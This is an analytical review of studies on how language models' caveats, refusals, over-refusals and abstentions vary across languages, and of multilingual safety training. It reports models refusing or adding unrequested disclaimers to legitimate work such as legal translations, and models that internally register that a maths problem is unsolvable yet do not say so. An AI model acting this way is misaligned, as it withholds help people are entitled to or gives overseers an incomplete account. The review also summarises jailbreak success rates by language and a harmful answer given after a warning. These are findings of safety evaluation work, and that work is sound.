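Even comparing a single model's answers across languages can mislead if the translated prompts suggest a different kind of user. Models referred patients and caregivers to a professional in 95% of answers, but clinicians in only 66%. The clinician prompts were terse and technical, while the patient prompts were casual and misspelled, so some of this difference may come from style. A translator who turns careless English into tidy, formal Turkish could therefore change the number of caveats, apart from any effect of the language itself.

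### Health answers in several languages

Few multilingual audits look at caveats separately. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) put 426 health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese to four models from 2024. GPT-4o divided each answer into five parts and compared each part with its English counterpart. The ranges below cover all four models and the three non-English languages.

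| Part of the answer | Inconsistent with English |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15–38% |
| Health benefits and outcomes | 31–63% |
| Guidelines and evidence | 38–78% |
| Public health and professional advice | 43–83% |
| Individual considerations and caveats | 60–86% |

The direct answer varied least across languages, and the caveats varied most. One sentence in the paper lists caveats among the consistent parts, but its figures show the opposite. Turkish answers often left out caveats, professional advice and evidence. Someone reading in Turkish might therefore get the same yes or no as an English reader, with less indication of when it applies.

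"Inconsistent" is a broad label. If the English answer mentions age and kidney disease and the Turkish one mentions only age, the pair counts as inconsistent, just as it would if the Turkish caveat were missing. A rate of 86% therefore does not mean that 86% of caveats disappeared. Some of the differences may also be appropriate local advice. Schlicht and colleagues didn't measure how much rewording a question in English would change the caveats.

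Xu and colleagues found almost no disclaimers to compare. They turned 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 English and Chinese prompts and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a scale from 1 (no meaningful disclaimers) to 5 (disclaimers dominate the answer), every model averaged between 1.001 and 1.002. At an average of 1.002, at most about nine of a model's 4,320 answers could have had even a light disclaimer. The choice of questions is probably part of the reason, since many asked for textbook facts, such as the age limits for a vaccine, and did not describe a sick person.

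The answers differed more in the information they left out, such as warning signs, thresholds and next steps. On another five-point scale, Chinese answers were about 0.15 points more informative than English ones overall, although Llama 3.3 did worse in Chinese. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.79 points, more than five times the average difference between the languages. Language mattered much more for Llama3-Med42-8B, a specialised medical model, which left out essential content in 45% of its Chinese answers and 24% of its English ones.

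An omission of this kind could matter more to the mother in Mombasa than a missing disclaimer. She probably already knows that the model is not a doctor, but she can act on advice that includes the temperature at which she should take the child to a clinic.

*Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions About Prolonged Disorders*, a smaller comparison of ChatGPT models in English and Italian, found that o1 recommended a health professional more often than 4o did. The difference was statistically significant only in Italian. That isn't evidence that the two languages differ, because the English gap could be nearly as large and just miss significance.

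### Claude in six European languages

In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6 to avoid differences between models. Baluta wrote 12 prompts in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish, and ran each prompt three times in each language, which gave 216 answers. Baluta, who has 12 years of experience in language assessment, was the only person to assess the quality of the answers, and did so closely for five of the prompts.

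In one deliberately unclear prompt, the user wrote "They said it would be better if we didn't come" and asked what to do, without explaining who "they" were or what the event was. In German, Claude asked for more information all three times. In English, it also pointed out the ambiguity and offered to help once the user gave more context, while in French it moved on to reflective advice.

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the Spanish answers. According to the results section, Claude picks an interpretation without saying so and gives practical advice. According to the discussion, it sets out several interpretations, suggests responses to each and asks for clarification. Under the first account, Spanish speakers got no sign that the model lacked information, whereas under the second they got more help than German speakers while they clarified the question. Baluta has published the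 Spanish answers, so anyone relying on this example can check them directly.

Another prompt asked for emotional support. Claude recommended professional help in all six languages, but German was the only language in which it named a crisis line, Telefonseelsorge, and gave its number. Baluta attributes this to German trust in institutions and to what the model has learned about support services in Germany. With three answers per language, the difference could also be chance, and Baluta doesn't report how many of the German answers contained the number.

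A crisis line, like the emergency numbers for Montreal and Lyon, helps only in the right country. This one is for Germany, while Austria and Switzerland have their own. A model that doesn't know the user's country has some reason to leave out a number when it answers in Spanish or English, which people speak in many countries. That reason is weaker for Italian, since most of its speakers live in Italy.

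French answers averaged 266 words, 30% more than the German average of 205. Baluta suggests that French speakers may be getting more information, but word counts exaggerate the gap because a single German word often takes several words in French. For example, Claude used *Gradientenabstieg* ("gradient descent") in one German answer, which in French is *descente de gradient*.

Answer length also affects the number of hedges per 100 words. If every answer contained exactly one hedge, the rate would be 0.49 in German and 0.38 in French, and Claude would seem more cautious in German. Baluta planned to measure hedges with a word list for each language, but the paper reports no hedge figures, so it doesn't show whether Claude expresses doubt more often in one of these languages than in another.

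### Answers to refugees' questions

Missing caveats can do more harm when users have little access to other help. The nonprofit Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), led by its founder, Roya Pakzad, assesses answers to questions that refugees and asylum seekers ask. It contains 655 evaluations based on 120 prompts. Native speakers compared English answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small with answers in Farsi, Arabic, Pashto or Sorani Kurdish.

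*Lost in AI mistranslation*, Respond Crisis Translation's account of work by its own linguists, describes one medical case. A person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss asked for herbal remedies, saying they could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to list remedies, warned that the symptoms were serious and advised medical care. In the other languages, it always listed remedies. This is a single scenario, and Gemini did not reliably give the warning in English either, but the symptoms it failed to warn about can indicate tuberculosis.

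The linguists also found referrals that could endanger people. One Farsi answer told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. An audit that only counted referrals would give this answer credit. Automated counts were also sometimes wrong because the project's model judge reported disclaimers that were not in the answers.

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani then tested whether guardrails, programs that check a model's input or output against a policy, could catch unsafe answers in both English and Farsi. Their policy required medical, legal and mental health answers to include disclaimers encouraging users to consult a professional. It also required answers to acknowledge when rules vary by region or may have changed.

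The researchers tested the same three models on 30 scenarios in each of the two languages. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, scored the answers from 1 (harmful or non-compliant) to 5 (safe and compliant). The table compares those scores with those from the FlowJudge guardrail, using the English policy.

| Model | Human, English answers | Human, Farsi answers | FlowJudge, English answers | FlowJudge, Farsi answers |
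|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

The human rater preferred the English answers from all three models. FlowJudge preferred the Farsi answers from two of them, so an aid organisation that relied on it could conclude that its Farsi users were getting the safer service.

A second guardrail, Glider, was stricter and rated the Farsi answers lower for all three models when it used the English policy. But translating only the policy into Farsi changed Glider's scores by at least two points in 22 to 32 of the 60 cases per model. The third guardrail, built on GPT-5-nano, failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one, while the human rater failed none of the 30.

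These scores combine accuracy, tone, privacy and other requirements, so they don't show how many Farsi answers lacked a caveat. Caveats mattered, for example, when the models were asked about appealing a rejected asylum claim in Italy. They gave deadlines of around 15 or 30 days, with inconsistencies between English and Farsi. FlowJudge had no way to look up the law, but it still described an answer as fully compliant.

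### Warnings outside the answer

Some warnings come from the product rather than the model. A chat app may display a fixed line such as "AI can make mistakes" below every conversation. The company writes and translates that line, so it can remain even if the model stops adding disclaimers. It can also be missing or badly translated in a language where the model gives good caveats.

Sharma and colleagues, Flathers and colleagues, and Baluta all accessed the models through APIs, which return only the model's text. Their counts therefore leave out fixed notices in the surrounding app, and none of these studies compares such notices across languages. Sharma and colleagues recommend that future work compare APIs with web interfaces.

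A comparison of notices would have to separate the app's display language from the language of the conversation. Someone who writes in Swahili in an app set to English may see only an English notice, even if the company has a good Swahili version.

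## Refusing and admitting ignorance in different languages

A model can also decline to answer, either by refusing a dangerous request or by abstaining when it doesn't know. It has to answer everything else, so a fair test needs both questions it should decline and questions it should answer.

### Two models in ten languages

Singapore's AI safety institute led a test of refusals with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*).

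The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Human raters judged an answer acceptable if it was safe and relevant. An acceptable answer did not have to be a refusal, because some requests were harmless and a model could respond to a harmful one with general facts or a legal alternative.

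The models appear in the results only as A and B, so readers can't tell which is which. Averaged over languages, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Model A scored above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%, and both stayed within roughly 10–15% of their English results. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language.

On average, the French results differed from the English ones by only about one percentage point. But the models did 6–8 points better in French on one set of requests for private information, and 8–10 points worse on attempts to trick them. On privacy as a whole, English trailed the best other language by about 8% for Model A and 14% for Model B.

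The models did worst at resisting attempts to trick them, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The Japanese team also ran the test itself, and the attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the gap.

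Many unacceptable answers began with a proper warning. When asked in French how to take the security tag off a shirt, a model explained that doing so without the shop's permission was illegal, then described several ways to do it.

Other answers were hard to call safe or unsafe. In Telugu, Farsi and Swahili, the models sometimes wrote text that made no sense or was unrelated to the request, and they often answered in the wrong language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score mostly measures English answers, which are little use to someone who reads only Telugu.

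In Farsi, the models often declined indirectly. Asked about creating malware, Model B stressed in English that this was unethical, but in Farsi it gave general information about software development. On denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said only that girls could benefit from education. The Farsi answer counted as acceptable, although a reader could easily miss the disagreement. Vij and colleagues note that a flat refusal can seem impolite in Farsi, French, Korean and Japanese. But a polite answer can still make the model's disagreement clear.

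A refusal can also be correct in one country and an over-refusal in another, even in the same language. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese rater judged answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested respect for copyright.

### What the model judge missed

A model judge also labelled the answers, and its reliability varied by language. Its labels differed from the human raters' on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they differed on no more than 5% of answers.

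The Japanese team published the counts for 400 requests about crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| Japanese answers | Human raters | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: refusals | 152 | 67 |
| Model 1: unacceptable answers | 81 | 41 |
| Model 2: refusals | 224 | 150 |
| Model 2: unacceptable answers | 30 | 11 |

The judge rated about 90% of Model 1's answers acceptable, but the human raters accepted only 80%. If the judge was nearly always right in English, researchers relying on it could miss a ten-point gap between the two languages.

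The judge also undercounted refusals in Farsi because it missed those that did not come at the beginning of an answer, including many indirect ones. In Swahili, it counted significantly more refusals than the human raters did, although it classified a reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal. Errors like these could create an apparent difference between Farsi and Swahili even if a model behaved identically in both.

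Human ratings have problems too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second look. Raters could also see the judge's labels, which may have made them agree more often than they otherwise would have. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers.

In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers from 2021 to 2025 and also concluded that safety mechanisms often work less well in languages other than English. The evidence is thinnest for languages with the fewest digital resources. Fewer than 8% of the datasets include a language from this group, while nearly 90% include at least one from the group with the most resources.

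The reviewers also counted simplified and traditional Chinese as one language, because not every paper specifies which it tested. This could hide differences between the two, since Claude Opus 4.8 named its maker correctly far more often in traditional characters than in simplified.

### Refusing the wrong requests

A model can have the same refusal rate in two languages but behave very differently in them. Suppose a model receives 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests in each language. In English, it refuses 45 harmful and 5 harmless ones. In Swahili, it refuses 28 harmful and 22 harmless ones. The refusal rate is 50% in both, but in Swahili the model hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of request.

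In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) found a more extreme case after giving four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, then 50 harmless requests in Somali.

| Model | Harmful English requests refused | Harmful Somali requests refused | Harmful Somali requests answered | Unclear Somali replies to harmful requests | Harmless Somali requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
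| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 12% |

In Somali, Aya refused harmless requests much more often than harmful ones. It refused only 5% of the 100 harmful requests, but it complied with only 4, compared with 17 in English. Nearly all its other replies were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language, so the refusal rate alone makes Aya look more permissive than it was.

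Weak Somali also explains much of the gap for the other models. Only nine of the 30 replies that counted as compliance were coherent Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. Among replies clear enough to classify, Gemma and Qwen each refused about 86% of the harmful requests. Llama refused 7 and complied with 12, so poor Somali can't account for its whole gap. The test had no English version of the harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether over-refusal is worse in Somali than in English.

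The setting of a request can matter more than its language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) used prompts on five sensitive topics from an over-refusal test. On average, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.8% of them in French and 16.4% in German. When the researchers added an opening that referred to a supreme court, the rates rose to 46.4% and 52.4%. An assistant could therefore seem consistent across languages in ordinary use but not in legal work.

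Some models show excessive caution by adding disclaimers rather than refusing. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had models translate between German, French and Italian. Llama and GPT-OSS refused some of the translations, while Llama, Apertus and Gemma added disclaimers. Counting only refusals would therefore miss the caution of Apertus and Gemma.

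*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which models refused to make hateful sentences less offensive. Across languages, the refused sentences were about as long as the others, which suggests that meaning or tone affects refusals more than length does.

### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish some of their refusal results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In a February 2026 card, Anthropic evaluated harmful and harmless requests separately, which avoids combining correct refusals and over-refusals in a single rate. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests well and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

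The two measures do not always improve together. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. These are overall results, which can improve even if a model gets worse in one language.

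Anthropic compared an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, across seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian) and found minimal differences. The model refused 0.06% of harmless requests overall, so if every language had equal weight, the rate in any one language could not have exceeded 0.42%. The comparison did not include any low-resource African language, such as Swahili or Somali.

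*HealMed* (2026), a medical test, offers some independent evidence on such languages. It collected 3,600 answers from each of four commercial models to open-ended questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Each language had 400 questions, so about 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in those two languages.

Newer models refused fewer questions. GPT-5.4 refused about two of its 3,600 questions, o4-mini one, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash none. So the mother in Mombasa is unlikely to get a flat refusal from these models when she asks a medical question. The count leaves out replies that declined part of a question but gave some useful information, so it could miss milder forms of over-refusal. It also does not measure how the models handle harmful requests.

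### Separating known from unknown questions

One way to test whether a model abstains when it should is to ask it questions that nobody could answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) used maths problems that lacked a key fact, stated one ambiguously, set unrealistic conditions, referred to unrelated objects or left out the question. The model was supposed to reply "I don't know" and explain why. A faithful translation keeps the fault, so the model should abstain in every language.

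The other method uses ordinary questions with known answers. Researchers let the model answer, then treat each wrong answer as one it should have withheld. The set of "unknown" questions can therefore differ by language. The split between known and unknown questions is only approximate, since some right answers are lucky guesses.

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, score these decisions by what they call abstain accuracy:

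$$\text{abstain accuracy} = \frac{\text{right answers given} + \text{wrong answers withheld}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

Abstain accuracy can mislead unless it is reported alongside ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model would get 80% of questions right in English and 40% in Telugu. If it always answers, its abstain accuracy is 80% in English and 40% in Telugu. If it always abstains, the scores are 20% and 60%, so it appears to recognize its limits better in Telugu, even though it abstains on every question regardless of whether it would get it right.

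Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o's stated confidence to decide when it should abstain on a translated knowledge test. Its abstain accuracy was 20.8% in Chinese and 53.1% in Kannada, a low-resource language of India. The method may have withheld nearly every answer, which would produce this pattern because there are more wrong answers to withhold in Kannada.

A model can abstain less without scoring clearly worse. Anthropic found that on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

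### Asking for feedback in several languages

Sun and colleagues build on *Teaching LLMs to Abstain Across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues. According to Sun and colleagues, the 2024 paper showed that existing abstention methods did worse in low-resource languages. In Feng and colleagues' method, a model comments on its own answer in several related languages, then uses the comments to decide whether the answer is right. The model may catch an error in one language that it misses in another.

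The comments can also be wrong, so CausalAbstain tries to ignore unhelpful ones. The model judges its answer "true" or "false" three times without comments and three times with comments in each language. Sun and colleagues then calculate two distances:

$$d_{\text{direct}} = \text{JSD}(V, C), \qquad d_{\text{feedback}} = \text{JSD}(V_F, V).$$

Here $V$ is the distribution of verdicts without comments, $V_F$ is the distribution with them, and $C$ is a fair coin toss. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. If the comments in any language shift the verdicts by more than the distance between $V$ and $C$, the method takes a majority vote over the verdicts from all languages. Otherwise, it ignores the comments.

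The table shows abstain accuracy on the translated knowledge test. The higher-resource languages are Chinese, Italian, Arabic and Indonesian, and the low-resource ones are Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada.

| Model | Feng's method, higher-resource | Feng's method, low-resource | CausalAbstain, higher-resource | CausalAbstain, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
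| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 47.1% | 57.8% | 55.5% |
| Aya-13B | 53.8% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 56.1% |

CausalAbstain mainly helped in low-resource languages, but GPT-4o still scored ten points lower there. Aya scored higher in those languages, perhaps only because it had more wrong answers to withhold.

The comparison of distances probably doesn't produce the gain. If the direct verdicts lean towards "true" and those with comments lean towards "false", the change between them crosses the 50:50 point. The change must then be larger than the distance from the direct verdicts to that point, so the method uses the verdicts with comments. If both sets lean the same way, the result is the same whichever set the method uses. Apart from ties and unreadable replies, the formulas should therefore give the same result as a simple vote over all the comments.

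The paper's own checks partly support this. On a set of commonsense questions, a simple vote scored exactly the same as the full method in 11 of 16 combinations of model and language. On the knowledge test, the full method scored about two points higher on average, which the published formulas don't explain. Ignoring the comments lowered the averages by 3–7 points, so the comments helped.

The best language for comments depended on the model, so switching to English does not reliably improve abstention. On the commonsense questions, ChatGPT's abstain accuracy was 58.8% with English comments and 50.8% with comments in the language of the question. GPT-4o's was 72.3% with English comments and 74.9% with comments in the language of the question.

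### Maths problems with no solution

Maths problems make it easier to see whether a model noticed that something was wrong. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested six open-weight models on 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions in English, French and Greek. They translated the problems from ReliableMath, an English test whose unsolvable versions leave out or contradict essential information. One problem gives a town 1,000 residents and then mentions "each of the 900 residents". A model might reasonably treat that as a typo, so an attempt to solve the problem doesn't prove that the model overlooked the contradiction.

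Most models rarely abstained when given an ordinary request to solve the problem. Only the two Qwen3 models did so often, on about 25% of the unsolvable problems. Although they solved fewer of the solvable problems in Greek (44–50%) than in English (52–54%), they recognised more unsolvable problems in Greek and wrongly abstained on fewer solvable ones.

All the models abstained much more when the prompt mentioned that the problem might be unsolvable. With this prompt, Gemma 4 and the Qwen3 models recognised unsolvable problems at similar rates in all three languages. But they also gave up on more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English, which a test with only unsolvable problems would not have shown.

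Two of the models were versions of Llama with extra training in one language. Krikri abstained most in Greek and French-Alpaca in French, but each also abstained on many more of the solvable problems in that language. The extra training seems to have made them more likely to abstain without making them much better at recognizing when they should.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also trained probes, simple programs that predict from a model's internal activity whether a problem is solvable. The probes tended to work best in English, but a single probe trained on all the languages did at least as well as separate probes for each language. This suggests that the models represent solvability in much the same way across languages.

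The researchers then checked how often the probe's prediction matched the verdict in the model's written answer. The table shows the match rate on unsolvable problems with the prompt that allowed abstention, and accuracy on solvable problems with the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Greek | Match, English | Match, Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3% | 56.5% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
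| Qwen3 30B | 54.3% | 49.8% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.1% | 43.5% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3% | 14.4% | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| Krikri 8B | 17.6% | 14.7% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

The prompt mattered much more than the language. Gemma's match in English was only 27.1% with the ordinary prompt. Many models apparently have usable information that a problem is faulty but don't report it until someone raises the possibility.

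Zoumpoulidi and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that multilingual models report their internal signal less faithfully in English, their strongest language. Across all problems and both prompts, only one multilingual model, Qwen3 4B, was significantly less faithful in English, while Llama 3.1 8B was significantly more faithful in English. The researchers also trained the probe on the correct labels, so its results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when writing an answer.

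### Do refusal and abstention fail together?

None of these studies measured refusal and abstention in the same model and language. The closest comparison is Llama 3.1 8B, which did worse outside English on both. It refused every harmful request in English but only 7% in Somali, and when the prompt allowed abstention, it abstained better in English than in French or Greek. In the Qwen models, only refusal dropped. Qwen 2.5 refused less than half as often in Somali as in English, while the newer Qwen3 models recognised unsolvable problems about as well in Greek as in English. Greek has far more text available than Somali, so the difference between the Qwen results could come from the languages rather than the behaviours.

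The most likely explanation is that refusing and admitting ignorance both fail when a model barely understands a language, because it can't recognise a dangerous request or an impossible question. When it understands the language well, one can probably fail without the other. For example, a model may notice that a Greek maths problem is missing a fact but still have learned little about refusing in Greek.

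When a model barely understands a language, its best reply may be to say so. The Telugu review in the joint exercise suggests that a model without rigorous testing in Telugu should answer most Telugu prompts by saying that it doesn't understand the language. A user who got that reply could try another language. The two models in the exercise almost never gave it, much as the models in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues seldom declined work they did badly. In one case, a model answered a Telugu question about someone's parents with a confused paragraph about a film star, leaving the user to guess whether it had refused, misunderstood or not known.

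## Whether safety training in one language carries over to others

In Dahir's test, Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests far less often in Somali than in English. Meta may have trained the model to refuse using mostly English examples, and that training may not have carried over to Somali. Or the model may understand Somali too poorly to recognize that a request is harmful. Comparing more released models won't show which explanation is right, because languages with little safety data tend to have little other training text too.

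A training experiment can separate the two explanations. Researchers take one model, train copies of it on different safety examples, and test every copy in every language. All the copies start with the same knowledge of Somali, so any difference between them must come from the training.

### Refusal training in twelve languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* describes an experiment on whether safety training carries over between languages. Its dataset, RefusEU, contains harmful requests in English and 11 other European languages, each paired with a refusal and a compliant reply. The researchers used 2,889 requests per language for training and 1,400 for testing.

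Meta's Llama models already refuse many harmful requests, which would make the effect of new training hard to see. The researchers therefore started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that other developers had altered so they rarely refused.

They trained these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request. DPO rewards the model for favouring the better answer over the worse one more strongly than it did before training. For one pair, the training minimises

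$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y_+$ is the refusal, $y_-$ is the compliant reply, $\pi$ is an answer's probability under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. The bracketed term starts at zero and grows as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the compliant reply.

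The table shows the share of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer. The higher-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
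| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Much of the effect of English-only safety training carried over to other languages, but the larger, 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests and 13.5% of Slovak ones. Training in all twelve languages cut those rates to 1.5% and 0.7%.

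The researchers conclude that English-only training is not enough, and the 70B results support that conclusion. They also write that training in all twelve languages gave the lowest rates for both models, but their figures show this only for the 70B model. In the 8B model, the twelve-language mix had the highest overall rate of the four mixes.

The twelve-language mix also has twelve times as many examples as the English one, so the extra training may partly explain the larger model's improvement. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, since the six-language mix was six times the size of the English one and still left Slovenian at 11.1%. Spreading 2,889 examples over all twelve languages would have been a cleaner comparison.

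The quality of the pairs also varied by language. A reviewer used machine translation to check 100 pairs per language and found that every refusal was genuine. But only 57 of the German compliant replies were dangerous, compared with 93 of the English ones, so the German pairs gave the model a less clear contrast to learn from.

The results may also overstate how well English training transfers to other languages. Meta had trained the original models to refuse before other developers altered them, so a few thousand English examples may have restored that behavior in several languages. Teaching refusal to a model that had never learned it could be harder.

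### Refusals in the wrong language

The researchers also trained twelve copies of the 8B model on one language each, with the same number of examples. Training in English worked best, with an average of 2.5% harmful answers across the twelve test languages, compared with 3.5% for French and 20.8% for Latvian. For seven of the eleven non-English languages, training in English worked better than training in the language itself. On Latvian requests, for example, the model trained in English gave 6.2% harmful answers, and the one trained in Latvian gave 8.1%.

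Part of the reason is that the model often stopped replying in the user's language. After English-only training, it answered 23% of Slovak requests in Slovak and 41% of Czech requests in Czech, while the original Llama almost always used the user's language. The published figures don't show which language replaced Slovak, but it was probably English in most cases, and a model that switches to English can refuse as it was trained to in English.

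Other runs fit this explanation. The copy trained in French answered only 8% of Slovak requests in Slovak, and 1.9% of its answers to Slovak requests were harmful. The copy trained in Italian answered 79% of them in Slovak, and 25.3% of its answers were harmful. But switching languages didn't always make a model safer. The copies trained in Lithuanian and Latvian also rarely answered in Slovak, yet 12% and 18% of their answers to Slovak requests were harmful.

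The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language, so its English-only results are better evidence of how well refusal carries over when the model replies in Slovak or Slovenian.

A safety score can count a reply as a success even if the user can't read it, as with the English answers to Telugu prompts. In an extreme case, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had the best safety results of the released models in the study, with harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests in any language. But it usually gave the same English refusal whatever the language of the request, and only about 1% of its replies to German requests were in German.

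### What the extra training cost

Scores on Global MMLU, the broad knowledge test, barely fell. The 70B model averaged 73.0% before the new training, 72.9% after English-only training and 72.7% after training in all twelve languages. The 8B model stayed at 52.4% after English-only training and fell to 52.0% after training in all twelve. The check covered nine of the twelve languages, plus Chinese and Korean.

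To test whether the models could write good replies as well as choose the right option, the researchers also gave them 50 everyday tasks in each language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request. A model judge rated the results from 1 to 5. After training in all twelve languages, the 70B model's average correctness score in the lower-resource languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because some columns of the published fluency and correctness scores are identical, which suggests a copying error.

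The study has no test of over-refusal. Every preferred answer in training was a refusal and every request in the safety test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on that test. Some of the lower correctness ratings could also come from refusals of ordinary tasks.

### Training the parts that languages share

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained only a small part of each of three small open-weight models. They looked for units that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for answering harmless ones. They then traced connections between these units from one layer to the next, in English and nine other languages. They call the connections that English has in common with another language "shared safety pathways".

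Disabling these pathways made harmful answers much more common outside English, while disabling the same number of random connections changed little.

The researchers then trained the models on harmful requests paired with safe answers, in English and in translation. They updated only the parameters tied to the English pathways, less than 1% of each model. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 48.56% to 1.35% in Swahili and from 40.12% to 2.12% in Bengali. On a second set, it fell from 37.78% to 5.71% in Swahili and from 49.52% to 10.79% in Bengali. GPT-4o judged the answers, so these figures depend on how well it handles Swahili and Bengali.

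Training on English examples alone worked less well than training on several languages. On the second set, Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful answers across five languages fell from 12.3% to 3.9% with English examples, and to 2.3% with the translations added. For Qwen3 8B, the rate was 23.4% with English examples and 8.3% with several languages. The paper gives two starting rates for Qwen3, 15.2% and 28.1%, so it's unclear whether English-only training made that model safer or less safe.

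Safety training can reduce harmful answers even in languages it didn't include. Miao and colleagues left out one language at a time, trained Gemma on the rest and tested it on the missing one. Over five such languages, the average rate of harmful answers on the second set fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

Unlike the RefusEU study, this one checked for over-refusal. It used XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. The researchers conclude that their method does not cause excessive refusal. That seems fair for Gemma and Llama, but Qwen3's refusal rate more than tripled. XSTest is in English, so it doesn't measure over-refusal in Swahili or Bengali, where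 the training changed the models most. The models still refused fewer than 1% of ordinary multilingual knowledge questions.

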